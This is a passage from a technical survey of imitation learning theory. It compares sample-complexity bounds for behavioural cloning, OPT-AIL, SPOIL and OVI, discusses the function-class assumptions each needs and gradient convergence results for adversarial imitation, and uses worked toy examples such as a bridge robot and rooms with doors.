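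Foster and colleagues also prove that neither bound can be improved in general. They give a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and two candidate rewards in which every learner has an expected gap of at least order H/N. This holds even if the learner can query the expert, knows the dynamics, and loses at most 1 through any single mistake. The bound also applies to AIL, because practice cannot teach a learner more about the dynamics than knowing them exactly.

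The lower bound is consistent with TV-AIL's horizon-free result, which covers only a special class of problems. Foster and colleagues' comparison concerns queries to the expert. They do not claim that practice in the environment is useless, and they describe the results for learners that know or can explore the dynamics as complementary to theirs. They also show that querying the expert can still help when each step has its own policy, because μ then replaces the larger factor H.

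We can see that the new bound agrees with the tabular one by counting policies. There are |A|^|S| deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, so log|Π| is |S| log|A| and the gap is of order H|S| log|A|/N. If each step may have its own rule, there are H separate rules to learn, which multiplies log|Π| by H and raises the gap to order H²|S| log|A|/N.

This also changes how to read the experiment with 19 good states. The clone learned each step separately, so it had one example per step. But the expert took the same action at every step. If the expert visited the good states about equally often, a single demonstration of 1,000 steps showed each of them about 53 times. A clone with one policy for all steps could have learned the expert's behaviour from that demonstration.

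### The factor of H claimed for OPT-AIL

Xu, Zhang and colleagues compare OPT-AIL with a behavioural cloning bound of order H³ log|Π_h|/ε², where Π_h is the policy class for one step. OPT-AIL needs order H² log C_R/ε² demonstrations, which is fewer by a factor of H if the reward class and Π_h have the same size. The cloning bound follows from the result of Foster and colleagues in the worst case, where the variance σ_E² takes its largest value, H², and Π combines a separate class for each step, so that log|Π| = H log|Π_h|. Xu, Zhang and colleagues note in a footnote that this is the worst case.

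The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except for the logarithm of the class size. It assumes H = 100, a target gap of ε = 10 and classes with log size ℓ = 10.

| Method | Expert | Class of log-size ℓ | Order | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | stochastic | policies, one class per step | H³ℓ/ε² | 100,000 |
| Cloning | stochastic | policies, shared by all steps | H²ℓ/ε² | 1,000 |
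| Cloning | deterministic | policies, one class per step | H²ℓ/ε | 10,000 |
| Cloning | deterministic | policies, shared by all steps | Hℓ/ε | 100 |
| OPT-AIL | any | rewards, one class per step | H²ℓ/ε² | 1,000 |

When the expert is stochastic and each step has its own policy class, OPT-AIL needs a hundredth of the demonstrations that cloning needs. OPT-AIL also has a separate reward at each step, but misjudging one of them changes the return by at most 1, whereas a wrong action can lose the reward of every later step. If all steps share one policy class of the same size, the difference disappears for a stochastic expert, and cloning has the smaller bound for a deterministic one.

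The comparison therefore depends first on whether the policy shares its parameters across steps. Foster and colleagues note that nearly all empirical work on imitation uses shared parameters, typically in one neural network for the whole episode. Yet a shared class can be larger than the class for one step. In one of their experiments, a language model learned to close brackets in the right order. Longer strings needed a more complex expert, and the gap between the clone and the expert grew with length. For a simulated walking robot, where the task stayed the same, the gap hardly changed between horizons of 50 and 500. If the shared class in the table needed a log-size of 1,000 instead of 10, cloning a stochastic expert would again take 100,000 demonstrations.

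The other main factor is the size of the reward class relative to the policy class. The table also leaves out the episodes of practice the learner needs in the environment. For the same H, ε and ℓ, OPT-AIL's theorem requires at least on the order of 10 million episodes times the generalised eluder coefficient. All five rows are only worst-case upper bounds.

### Simple rewards and imperfect policy classes

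A reward class R is not always simpler than a policy class. Suppose the expert is optimal, the learner knows the dynamics, and each reward in R has one optimal policy. The learner can then compute these policies in advance and restrict behavioural cloning to this set of at most |R| policies.

If the dynamics are unknown, the list needs a policy for every combination of a reward and a model of the environment. The log of its size can be as large as log|R| + log|P|, where P is the class of possible models. Suppose a delivery robot must reach one of 100 addresses in a town where any of 50 streets may be permanently closed. The addresses contribute log 100 ≈ 4.6 and the closures log 2^50 ≈ 34.7. Behavioural cloning may need enough demonstrations to cover both, a total of 39.3. AIL can discover the closures by driving around, so its demonstrations need to cover only the addresses, which contribute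 4.6.

The expert's behaviour can also be complicated in ways that do not affect the return. Foster and colleagues give a two-step problem in which the expert's random choices at the first step are very complex, but the learner can correct any mistake at the second. Behavioural cloning over the policy class Π needs more demonstrations as those choices become more complex. DAgger needs the same number of episodes however complex they are, because it only has to learn the correction. AIL with a small reward class R could benefit similarly, since it only has to match the expert's return under the rewards in R.

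Cloning loses much of its guarantee if no policy in Π matches the expert. Suppose the best policy in Π is wrong at 0.1% of the steps on the expert's path. A clone trained to minimise the number of wrong actions can then have a gap of order H² × 0.001, or 10 when H = 100, however many demonstrations it has. Training with log loss avoids the extra factor of H if some policy in Π is close to the expert in χ² divergence, a strict measure of distance, over whole trajectories. This condition is demanding because a fixed mismatch at each step adds up over a longer episode.

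AIL needs an accurate reward class, but its policy class does not have to contain the expert, so the expert can be a person whose habits no network reproduces exactly. If some reward in R is within 0.001 of the true one everywhere, the reward error adds at most 0.2 to the gap at H = 100, by the earlier bound of 2Hξ. The reward error of 0.001 is not directly comparable with the clone's error of 0.1%, because the reward has to be accurate even in states that the expert never visits. OPT-AIL also needs a suitable Q-class.

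Behavioural cloning doesn't need a class of Q-functions or a class of rewards. Its guarantee holds for any true reward whose total is bounded, however hard the environment is to explore. It also never requires the learner to try unfamiliar actions during training, any of which could make a robot fall off a real bridge.

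## What the function classes must be able to represent

OPT-AIL's guarantee requires a reward class that contains the true reward and a Q-class that is Bellman complete for every reward in that class. Behavioural cloning needs neither, but its policy class must contain a policy that matches the expert. A designer usually must choose these classes before knowing the task's dynamics, so it matters which assumptions a learner can avoid. Results from 2025 and 2026 give a partial answer. Knowing the true reward is not enough, but two other methods learn Q-functions from the expert without choosing a reward.

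### Completeness for every reward

Completeness, the condition that the Q-class contains every regression target, keeps regression errors from accumulating. If a target lies outside the class, the learner can only fit the nearest function inside it. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the resulting errors can add up over the horizon until the algorithm settles on a poor solution, and designers can rarely verify completeness in advance.

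Enlarging a Q-class can break completeness, which *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names as a drawback of the assumption. The zero function did this in the earlier example, but it can happen even if every function in the class is a sensible candidate. Suppose the designer of the bridge robot knows that rolling earns 1 but doesn't know the wind. Either there are no gusts, or a gust blows the robot into the river after half of all rolls. The optimal value of rolling on the bridge is then:

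| Step | No gusts | Gusts after half of all rolls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

A class that contains both columns satisfies realizability with or without gusts, but it is not complete in either case. With gusts, the Bellman operator turns the value 2 at step 2 into 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 at step 1, where the class has only 3 and 1.75. Without gusts, it turns 1.5 into 2.5, which is also missing. Adding 2 and 2.5 at step 1 makes the class complete on a three-step bridge. On a longer bridge, every function added at one step requires more functions at the step before it.

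Each reward has its own Bellman operator, so a Q-class that is complete for one reward class may not be complete for a larger one. With H steps, m candidate rewards per step and M candidate models of the dynamics, the Q-class at the first step needs up to m^H · M functions for realizability and up to m^H · M^(H−1) for completeness. For H = 10, m = 2 and M = 1,000, the natural logarithms of these numbers are about 14 and 69.

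A second function class can limit this growth. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also considers a class of candidate rewards, uses a richer class G alongside the Q-class F. G must contain the result of applying each Bellman operator to any function in F, but no class has to contain the results of applying them to G. In the example above, the logarithm of the size of G at the first step would be about 21. OPT-AIL uses a single class as both F and G.

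### Removing completeness for a fixed reward

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that even for a fixed reward, efficient learning needs some structure beyond realizability, so completeness cannot be dropped without another assumption in its place. Xu and colleagues, who introduced OPT-AIL, cite *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila and four co-authors, 2024) for techniques that remove the completeness assumption. They require instead that a second function class contain the density ratios. A density ratio is how often a policy visits a state-action pair, divided by how often the pair appears in the data.

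Density ratios allow the learner to average Bellman errors without squaring them. In the earlier example with random gusts, false last-step values of 0.75 on the bridge and 0.25 in the river had a lower squared loss than the correct values of 1 and 0. Without squaring, the noise from the gusts averages out, so the loss needs no correction. But real errors can also cancel. The false values are 0.25 too low on the bridge and 0.25 too high in the river, so their average error is 0 when half of the data come from each place. A policy that always turns at the second step ends in the river every time. Weighting the data by this policy's density ratios gives an average error of 0.25, which shows that the values are false.

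Xu and colleagues did not extend these techniques to AIL, nor did Zhou and colleagues in their 2026 theorem. One advantage of an extension would be that the density ratio of a given policy does not depend on the reward. However, the ratio class would have to cover the policies the learner might adopt under any reward in R.

### Why knowing the reward is not enough

A learner can need a lot of data even when its reward class contains only the true reward. For any X and any ε up to 1/4, Viano and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems with order X states. For every algorithm, the family includes a problem on which it needs at least order X/ε rounds to reach an expected gap of ε. In each round, the learner runs a policy of its choice and may ask for the expert's action in every state it reaches. Rewards and transitions are deterministic, and all problems in the family have the same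 known reward.

The difficulty is that the reward specifies which states are good but not which actions lead to them. For example, suppose a robot starts each episode either in a hall or in one of X small rooms. The hall and the rooms each have two doors. Both doors in the hall lead to a charging station. In each room, one door leads to the station and the other to a cupboard, and the correct door varies from room to room. The robot knows that it earns 1 at the station and 0 elsewhere, but it can't tell from this which door to take in a room.

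Suppose the robot starts in a room with probability 4ε, and all X rooms are equally likely. In the room, it can ask the expert or try a door, and either action reveals the correct door for that room only. In K rounds it therefore learns the correct door for at most 4εK rooms on average, which is at most half of the rooms if K = X/(8ε). In the other rooms it has to guess, and it is wrong half the time, averaged over all arrangements of the doors. The expected gap is then at least 4ε × ½ × ½ = ε.

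With 1,000 rooms and ε = 0.01, the robot needs at least 12,500 rounds. Demonstrations would count towards the same total, because each one also starts in only one room. A one-step problem does not have this difficulty, since a learner that knows the reward can take the action with the highest reward.

This result is compatible with OPT-AIL's theorem, which accounts for the difficulty of learning the dynamics in its interaction bound. With a single known reward, log C_R is 0 and the theorem requires few demonstrations. But a designer who doesn't know the doors has to include a Q-function for each of the 2^X possible arrangements, so log C_F is at least 0.69X. The interaction bound contains log C_F/ε², which is larger than X/(8ε). It also contains the generalised eluder coefficient, which grows with the number of rooms because trying a door in one room reveals nothing about the others. A Q-class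 with only the correct arrangement would make the bound small, but the designer would then have told the robot which doors to take.

### Two ways to write the imitation gap

Q-functions combine the reward with the dynamics, so a method that learns them directly can avoid choosing a reward. The performance-difference lemma connects Q-functions to the imitation gap. Let Q^π be the Q-function of the learner's policy π under the true reward, and let V^π_h(s) be its average over the actions that π takes in state s. Along the expert's trajectories, the Bellman equation gives

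E[ Q^π_h(s_h, a_h) − V^π_h(s_h) ] = E[ r_h + V^π_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) − V^π_h(s_h) ]

When we add this over all steps, the values cancel except for −V^π_1(s_1), which is minus the learner's return. The rewards add up to the expert's return. The sum is therefore the imitation gap:

V(π_E, r⋆) − V(π, r⋆) = Σ over h of E_E[ Q^π_h(s, a) − V^π_h(s) ]

where E_E is an average over the expert's states and actions. Exchanging the two policies and changing the sign gives a second formula, in which E_π is an average over the learner's states and actions:

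V(π_E, r⋆) − V(π, r⋆) = Σ over h of E_π[ V^E_h(s) − Q^E_h(s, a) ]

Here Q^E and V^E are the expert's value functions. The first formula uses the expert's states and the learner's values, and the second uses the learner's states and the expert's values. For the robot that turns with probability 0.1 on the calm bridge, they divide the gap among the steps differently but give the same total:

| Step | Expert's states, learner's values | Learner's states, expert's values |
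|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × 2.71 = 0.271 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.190 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.100 | 0.81 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.081 |
| Gap | 0.561 | 0.561 |

### SPOIL and the learner's Q-functions

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, build an offline method on the first formula. The learner can't compute Q^π because it never sees the reward. But if a class F contains Q^π, the gap is at most

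max over Q in F of Σ over h of E_E[ Q_h(s, a) − Q_h(s, π) ]

where Q_h(s, π) is the average of Q_h over the actions that π takes in s. Minimising this maximum over π is a saddle-point problem like the AIL game, except that the opponent chooses a Q-function instead of a reward. The average is over the expert's states, so the demonstrations are enough to estimate it, without a model or any practice.

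The algorithm, SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning), alternates two steps:

1. It picks the Q_k in F that gives the expert the largest estimated lead over the current policy π_k.
2. It makes π_{k+1}(a | s) proportional to π_k(a | s) · exp(η Q_k(s, a)).

It then returns one of its policies at random. Unlike in OPT-AIL, the policy is the no-regret learner and the Q-function is the best response. The proof uses the fact that Q_k maximises the estimated lead. The learner's actual Q-function therefore cannot give a larger lead, so the policy's regret and the sampling error together bound the gap.

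The analysis uses an infinite horizon with discount factor γ and multiplies returns by 1 − γ so that they lie between 0 and 1. If every Q^π is a weighted sum of d known features, SPOIL needs order d/((1 − γ)²ε²) state-action pairs from the expert, up to logarithmic factors. For a general class with covering number C, it needs order log|A| log C/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴). Halving ε therefore multiplies the data needed by 4 in the linear case and by 16 in the general case.

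The rates differ because SPOIL reuses its demonstrations, so its estimates must be accurate for every policy it could produce, just as AIL's must be accurate for every reward. After K rounds, the policy depends on the sum of K Q-functions. In the linear case, d weights still describe this sum, however large K is. In a general class, the sum can depend on all K functions separately, which multiplies the logarithm of the covering number C by about K. The gap is then of order 1/√K + √(K log C/N), where N is the number of samples. Making both terms at most ε takes K of order 1/ε² and therefore N of order 1/ε⁴.

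SPOIL makes no assumption about the expert's policy, which may even change over time or depend on the past. But F must contain the Q-function of every policy, including poor ones. Linear Markov decision processes satisfy this condition when the reward is linear in the same features. Requiring it only for policies that SPOIL can produce weakens the condition less than it seems to, because adding functions to F also allows SPOIL to produce new policies, whose Q-functions must be in F as well.

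Moulin and colleagues tested SPOIL in a random linear problem with 500 states, 1,000 actions and seven features. One expert's policy was simple in these features, and the other's was a three-layer neural network. SPOIL did well with both, while cloning struggled with the neural-network expert even though its policy class contained that expert. The experiment favoured SPOIL because the environment was much simpler than the policy class. Moulin and colleagues acknowledge that the environment is often more complex than the policy class, and expect cloning to do better in such cases.

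### OVI and the expert's Q-function

The second formula leads to a weaker requirement. If F contains the expert's Q-function, the gap is at most

Σ over h of max over Q_h in F_h of E_π[ Q_h(s, π_E) − Q_h(s, π) ]

The class no longer has to represent the value of every policy the learner might try. But the average is now over the states the learner visits, and Q_h(s, π_E) depends on what the expert would do in those states. OVI, the interactive method of Viano and colleagues, gets this information by querying the expert.

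If the whole policy changed in every round, its states would change too, and the learner would need new answers each time. OVI avoids this by training one step of the episode at a time. For each step h, starting from the first, it does the following:

1. It runs the finished policy for steps 1 to h − 1, records the states reached at step h, and asks the expert for an action in each.
2. It keeps these states and answers fixed and repeats SPOIL's two updates for K rounds, using only Q_h and π_h.
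3. It averages the action probabilities of the K policies and makes the result its final policy for step h.

The states at step h depend only on the policies for earlier steps, so training π_h doesn't change the state distribution on which the learner evaluates it. Once the earlier policies are fixed, the objective for step h is also linear in π_h, so averaging action probabilities is valid here, unlike in the earlier bridge example. If the robot sometimes falls into the river at the first step, the data for the second step will include states in the river, and the expert can show how to climb out.

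OVI's guarantee requires order H⁵ Q_max⁴ log|A| log|F|/ε⁴ expert queries, where Q_max is the largest possible total reward. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, Q_max is H and the bound grows like H⁹. For a convex F, the dependence on ε improves to 1/ε². The variant OVI+ achieves this rate for expert queries in general classes by reusing the expert's answers, but it still needs order 1/ε⁴ episodes of practice. Another variant, Q-OVI, reaches 1/ε² for both queries and episodes, but it must keep a list of representative functions from F, which is impractical for neural networks. Viano and colleagues leave open whether value-based imitation must depend so heavily on the horizon.

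The expert's Q-function can be much simpler than its policy. Suppose the bridge robot's camera also shows n lights on the far bank, each on or off, and the expert chooses between rolling slowly and rolling fast by a complicated rule based on the lights. Cloning has to learn the rule, while the Q-function only has to give both speeds the same value and turning a lower one. Viano and colleagues analyse a similar problem in which a policy class that covers every possible expert has a covering number whose base-2 logarithm is at least 2^n − n − 1. For n = 10 this is 1,013, while a class with two parameters contains all these experts' Q-functions. However, one simple policy is optimal throughout their example, so it shows only that the expert is hard to represent.

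For an optimal expert, a designer can also convert a suitable policy class into a value class that is no larger. Each policy becomes a function that assigns the maximum value to the actions the policy might take and 0 to all others. OVI's guarantee still holds, even though this function usually isn't the expert's true Q-function. The conversion fails for an expert that makes mistakes. If the expert takes the good action 90% of the time and the bad one 10% of the time, the new function assigns both the same value. A learner that relies on it takes each action half the time and loses 0.4 per step.

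Viano and colleagues also apply OVI in theory to language models that learn from worked solutions. The state is the text so far and each action adds a token, so the learner knows the dynamics and the lower bound for a known reward does not apply. An earlier method learns to judge complete answers, but then has to search all possible answers, whose number grows exponentially with length. OVI avoids this search by choosing one token at a time. Its value class must be able to represent the expert's chance of success from any partial solution, and the expert must be available to continue the learner's own attempts. Viano and colleagues did not test this on a language model.

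### Why demonstrations alone are not enough for OVI's assumption

An offline learner needs a function class that contains more than the expert's Q-function. Suppose a robot starts in a room whose left door leads to station A and whose right door leads to station B. Each station has two sockets, one of which works. The expert always goes left and uses the working socket in A. Both doors have the same value under the expert's policy, because the expert would also pick the working socket in B. Let the class F contain two functions, one for each possible working socket in B.

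The demonstrations never show station B, so a learner can't tell from them which function is correct. A learner that chooses actions only by their values treats the two doors alike and goes to B half the time. There it picks the wrong socket half the time, so its expected gap is 1/4 in the worse of the two cases, however many demonstrations it has. Viano and colleagues use a two-step problem with three states to prove a bound of exactly this size for a broad group of methods that turn learned Q-functions into policies. Cloning avoids the problem here because it learns to go left.

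Cloning also fails when there are many rooms. In a variant of the example with the hall and the X small rooms, one door in each room leads to station A and the other to station B. The expert always takes the door to A, but which door that is varies from room to room, so no offline method can identify it in a room missing from the demonstrations. Viano and colleagues prove that offline learners can need order X/ε demonstrations in two-step problems like this, even with only two functions in F. OVI needs just one query in station B, because it can take either door once it knows which socket works there.

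SPOIL's assumption excludes such a small class, because F would also have to contain the Q-function of a policy that uses the wrong socket in B. That function assigns the door to B a value of 0, so SPOIL would learn to avoid the door in the one-room problem. With X rooms of unknown layout, F would have to contain functions for all the arrangements of the doors, and SPOIL's bound would grow with X.

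SPOIL can also succeed when its function class is only guaranteed to represent the expert's Q-function, if the expert is optimal and its demonstrations cover the states that the learner might reach. The bound then grows with the fourth power of a coefficient that measures how poor this coverage is. Viano and colleagues do not expect the condition to be easy to satisfy in practice.

### Experiments with smaller networks

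Viano and colleagues tested whether OVI's weaker requirement helps when the learner's network is too small to copy the expert. They used four control tasks from Gymnasium, including CartPole. The expert in each task was a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. The learners also had two hidden layers, but with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons in each. Cloning and SPOIL received 10 expert trajectories, while DAgger and OVI had 10 rounds in which the expert labelled the learner's trajectories. Each comparison used 50 random seeds.

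At width 64, cloning and DAgger did well in all four tasks, but their returns fell as the networks shrank. OVI did best across the range of widths and still performed well at the smallest. SPOIL's performance generally fell faster than OVI's, especially in CartPole and Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-link arm. DAgger also had access to the expert, and SPOIL also learned values, so neither feature alone explains OVI's advantage.

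The results support the theory only indirectly. Width is a rough measure of what a network can represent, and nobody checked whether the small networks could represent the expert's Q-function. The experiments also used a version of OVI with one policy for all steps, but the theorem covers step-by-step training. They did not include an AIL method, so they don't show whether a small network would do better with expert queries or with a learned reward and more practice.

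### Asking the expert and practising alone

OVI and AIL both let the learner act in the environment, but only OVI also lets it query the expert's action in the states it reaches.

| Method | What the classes must contain | Access besides demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | the expert's policy | none |
| SPOIL | the Q-function of every policy | none |
| OVI | the expert's Q-function | practice and expert queries, in place of demonstrations |
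| OPT-AIL | the true reward, and a Q-class complete for every reward | practice |
| MB-AIL | the true reward and the true dynamics | practice |

In the problem with two stations, an AIL learner can discover by practice that a door leads to station B, where the expert never goes, and take the other door. It has to do this separately for every room, and it may never find out which socket works in B. An OVI learner can ask about the socket once, but someone must be available to answer during training, and the questions can be hard. For example, a driver teaching a car would have to say what they would do during a skid they would never have caused.

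## Whether gradient training reaches the guaranteed solution

The sample-complexity theorems assume that the learner nearly solves an optimisation problem in every round. OPT-AIL's theorem, for example, adds any remaining optimisation error to the gap but gives no method for keeping that error small. Practical AIL programs use neural networks for the reward, Q-function and policy, and train each with small gradient steps. A guarantee for such a program would require proof that these steps approach the solution and that the network classes are small enough for the sample bounds to be useful.

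### Stationary points

*On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that alternating gradient steps on the reward and the policy converge to a stationary point. At such a point, no small change to the reward or the policy alone improves its own objective to first order. The proof covers rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, with each step using a small batch of data. The standard theory of convex games does not apply because the game is not convex in the policy.

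A stationary point can be a very poor solution. Suppose the only rewards in R give c, a number between 0 and 1, for rolling at the last step on the bridge and 0 for everything else. If the learner rolls with probability p_h at step h, its return is c · p_1 p_2 p_3, and the expert's is c. A learner that always turns has p_1 = p_2 = p_3 = 0. The derivative of its return with respect to p_1 is c · p_2 p_3 = 0, and the other two derivatives are also 0. The best reward has c = 1, so the gap is 1, the largest possible, but gradient steps don't change the learner's policy.

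This trap disappears if episodes start equally often at each of the three steps. The derivative with respect to p_3 is then at least 1/3, so the learner learns to roll at the last step first, then at the second, then at the first. Proofs that policy gradients reach the best policy for a fixed reward typically need this kind of coverage. OPT-AIL gets coverage from optimism, which the gradient methods below do not use.

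### Conditions for a global solution

*When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) points out that a policy method that converges globally for a fixed reward may fail to do so when its steps alternate with reward updates. Earlier work had proved global convergence with alternating updates in two special cases. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019) covers linear quadratic regulators, control problems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action and the cost is quadratic. It proves that alternating gradient steps converge to the game's unique saddle point, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor per step. If each step multiplies the error by 0.9, for example, 44 steps reduce it a hundredfold.

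Zhang and three co-authors (2020) analysed very wide neural networks for both the policy and the reward. Each weight in such a network moves so little during training that the output stays close to a linear function of the weights. The theory therefore covers only networks whose features stay effectively fixed at their random starting values. As Guan and colleagues describe the result, it also requires the environment to have a linear structure, though possibly with infinitely many dimensions, and training reaches only a neighbourhood of the global solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on what the networks can represent.

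Guan and colleagues drop the linear structure and allow any environment with finitely many states and actions. Their main condition concerns the reward. Write w for the reward's parameters and ψ(w) for a penalty on them. For every policy, the objective

V(π_E, r_w) − V(π, r_w) − ψ(w)

must be strongly concave in w, which means that it curves downward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The best reward is then unique and changes only a little when the policy changes a little. In the two-action example, by contrast, the best reward jumped from one extreme to the other. The penalty on rewards that Zhou and colleagues use to get fast rates has a similar effect.

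The algorithm takes many gradient steps on the reward, until it is nearly optimal for the current policy, and then takes one policy step. Guan and colleagues prove global convergence for several kinds of policy step. T is the number of policy steps, and the last column counts all samples needed for an error of ε, without logarithms:

| Policy step | Policy | Error after T steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
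| projected gradient | table | 1/((1 − γ)³√T) | 1/ε⁴ |
| Frank–Wolfe | table | 1/((1 − γ)³√T) | 1/ε⁴ |
| trust region | table | 1/((1 − γ)²√T) | 1/ε³ |
| trust region, regularised task | table | 1/((1 − γ)³T) | 1/ε² |
| natural gradient | smooth nonlinear class | 1/((1 − γ)²√T) | 1/ε⁴ |

Only the last row allows a policy class such as a neural network. The fourth row has the best rate, but it applies to a task with a regularised objective.

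For linear rewards, any strongly convex penalty, however small, provides strong concavity. Nonlinear rewards may need a large one. Suppose the gradient of r_w with respect to w changes by at most L per unit change in w. The difference between the two returns can then curve upward by as much as 2L/(1 − γ), and a penalty of (c/2)|w|² is certain to outweigh this only if c is larger. With L = 1 and γ = 0.99, c must exceed 200 for this certainty, so the penalty exceeds 100 when w has length 1. Guan and colleagues' guarantee bounds the worst-case gap by ε plus the largest value of the penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap can never exceed 100, so every policy would satisfy the bound. A much smaller penalty might be enough for a particular network, but that would require a separate proof.

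| Result | Setting | What training reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | rewards linear in fixed features | a stationary point |
| *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* | linear quadratic control | the unique saddle point |
| Zhang and co-authors | linear-type environment, very wide networks | a neighbourhood of the global solution |
| Guan and colleagues | finite states and actions, strongly concave objective | the global solution of the penalised game |

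Guan and colleagues' algorithm nearly solves the reward problem before each policy step. Chen and colleagues note that practitioners rarely use such methods because solving the reward problem that closely takes too much computation. Their own algorithm doesn't do this, so it is closer to practice, but it has a weaker guarantee.

Guan and colleagues' algorithm also draws a new expert trajectory for every gradient step on the reward. Their analysis thus has no fixed set of N demonstrations to overfit. A separate theorem by Chen and colleagues covers that problem. It assumes that the learner has already nearly solved the game on n demonstrations of T steps each, and that the expert's behaviour quickly forgets its past. Ignoring the confidence level, the solution's worst-case gap per step then exceeds the best achievable one by at most order

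B √( ζ log C_R / (nT) )

plus the optimisation error, where B bounds the reward and ζ measures how long the expert's behaviour takes to forget its past. With ten demonstrations of 1,000 steps and ζ = 50, the data are worth about 200 independent samples. One long demonstration can replace several short ones here, which the episodic theorems do not allow. But nobody has joined this theorem to a proof that gradient steps on a general network nearly solve the game.

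### Covering numbers and eluder dimensions of networks

To apply OPT-AIL's theorem to a neural network, we need a bound on the network's covering number. A simple one counts weights. Take a network with D layers, P weights in total, and weight matrices that never stretch a vector. If the state features and the action features each have length at most 1, changing every matrix by a small amount u changes the output by at most √2 · Du. Covering the matrices finely enough for accuracy ρ in the output gives

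log C_R ≤ P log(1 + 2√2 · D/ρ)

The reward network in the OPT-AIL experiments has two hidden layers of 256 units. With 24 inputs it has about 72,000 weights, ignoring offsets, and at ρ = 0.01 the bound is about 485,000. For a task of 1,000 steps and a target gap of 10% of the largest return, H²/ε² is 100, so the theorem's guarantee requires on the order of 49 million demonstrations. Bounds based on the magnitudes of the weights can be smaller, but the experiments used between one and ten demonstrations.

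The eluder dimension can be much worse, even for a single neuron. Consider the functions

f_w(x) = 2 · max(0, w · x − ½)

where w and x are vectors of length 1. The function equals 1 at x = w and 0 at every x that lies at least 60 degrees away. In 24 dimensions there are 196,560 directions of which no two are closer than 60 degrees. If each is an available action and all of them earn 0, the neuron can predict 1 for an untried action while correctly predicting 0 for all the others. This is the earlier example of the 1,000 buttons again, and the generalised eluder coefficient must be about 197,000. The logarithm of the covering number is only about 150 at accuracy 0.01, because the neuron has just 24 weights. A small covering number therefore does not imply that exploration is easy.

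These calculations allow for the worst function in the class. A network trained by gradient steps may rarely produce such isolated peaks, and the states a robot can reach may fill only a small part of the input space. Either could explain why practical learners need so little data, but the theorems don't assume either one.

### OPT-AIL as analysed and as trained

Xu, Zhang and colleagues also wrote a neural version of OPT-AIL, which differs from the analysed algorithm in almost every step:

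| | Analysed | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | no-regret choice in every round | one gradient step, with a gradient penalty |
| Q-function | near-minimiser of the Bellman loss | one gradient step towards a delayed target |
| Correction for noise | a second minimisation | the delayed target network |
| Optimism | high value at the first state | advantage over random actions in all stored states |
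| Policy | greedy in the Q-function | a separate network, trained by gradient steps |
| Policy used | random choice among all K | the latest |

The delayed target network is a slowly updated copy of the Q-network. It supplies the next state's value in the regression, and the gradient step does not change it. In the earlier example with gusts, minimising the squared loss over both steps at once moved the last-step values closer together to make the step-2 targets less noisy. With a delayed copy, the last-step values are fitted only to their own rewards, which removes this effect. The copy therefore serves part of the purpose of the subtracted term in the theory, but the theorem's bound on ε_Q does not follow, because the program no longer minimises one fixed loss.

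The trained version also makes the optimism term much weaker than the theorem prescribes. It subtracts from the loss λ times the average amount by which the Q-values of the policy's actions exceed those of random actions, taken over stored and expert states. Xu, Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.001. The theorem's λ multiplies a value at the first state and belongs to a loss summed over all episodes, so a rough comparison requires dividing it by the number of stored transitions. For 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, the result is at least about 4, even if d is 200,000.

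The gradient penalty adds (|∇r| − 1)² to the reward's loss, where ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to its inputs, evaluated at points between the expert's data and the learner's data. It prevents the reward from jumping sharply between nearly identical states. Without it, a flexible network could use such jumps to separate the expert from a learner that behaves the same way. But the penalty is not convex. With one input x, the rewards x and −x both have a penalty of 0, while their average, the zero reward, has a penalty of 1. The standard no-regret proofs assume convexity, so they do not cover the penalised problem.

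### Training the reward on old data

Earlier practical methods trained the reward on a replay buffer, a store of transitions from all policies so far. This looks like a mistake, because the game compares the expert with the current policy. The methods worked anyway, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, a no-regret method. In round k it chooses the reward that minimises

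Σ over i < k of [ V̂(π_i, r) − V̂(π_E, r) ] + βψ(r)

where ψ is a regulariser with weight β. The sum of V̂(π_i, r) over past rounds is k times the average total reward of the stored trajectories. So a program that trains the reward to separate the expert from the whole buffer is minimising the same sum. In the earlier two-action example, this kind of memory kept the mixture close to the expert.

The buffer in the experiments holds 500,000 transitions, as many as the learner collects, so it never discards data from the early policies. This matches the theory, which gives every past round the same weight. The gradient update matches it less well, because the program takes only one step on the sum of the losses. Online gradient descent, which has a no-regret guarantee for convex problems, would take that step on the newest loss alone, and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader would fully minimise the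 sum.

Also, the explanation is about the mixture of all policies, while the program uses the latest one. Suppose the robot turned into the river in each of its first 99 episodes and rolls fast for the first time in the 100th. Fast rolling then makes up 1% of the stored first steps, so the reward reacts weakly to this new difference from the expert. That weight is right for the mixture but too small for someone who deploys the latest policy.

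A learner that changes its policy slowly can also justify reusing data from earlier policies if it keeps only the most recent data. With mirror-descent steps as small as those in OAL, one update changes the return under any reward between 0 and 1 by at most order H²√(log|A|/K). The returns of the last m policies therefore differ from the current policy's return by at most m times this amount, which becomes negligible if m is small compared with √K. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) separately analyzes AIL with off-policy data, meaning data from policies other than the current one.

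### The OPT-AIL experiments

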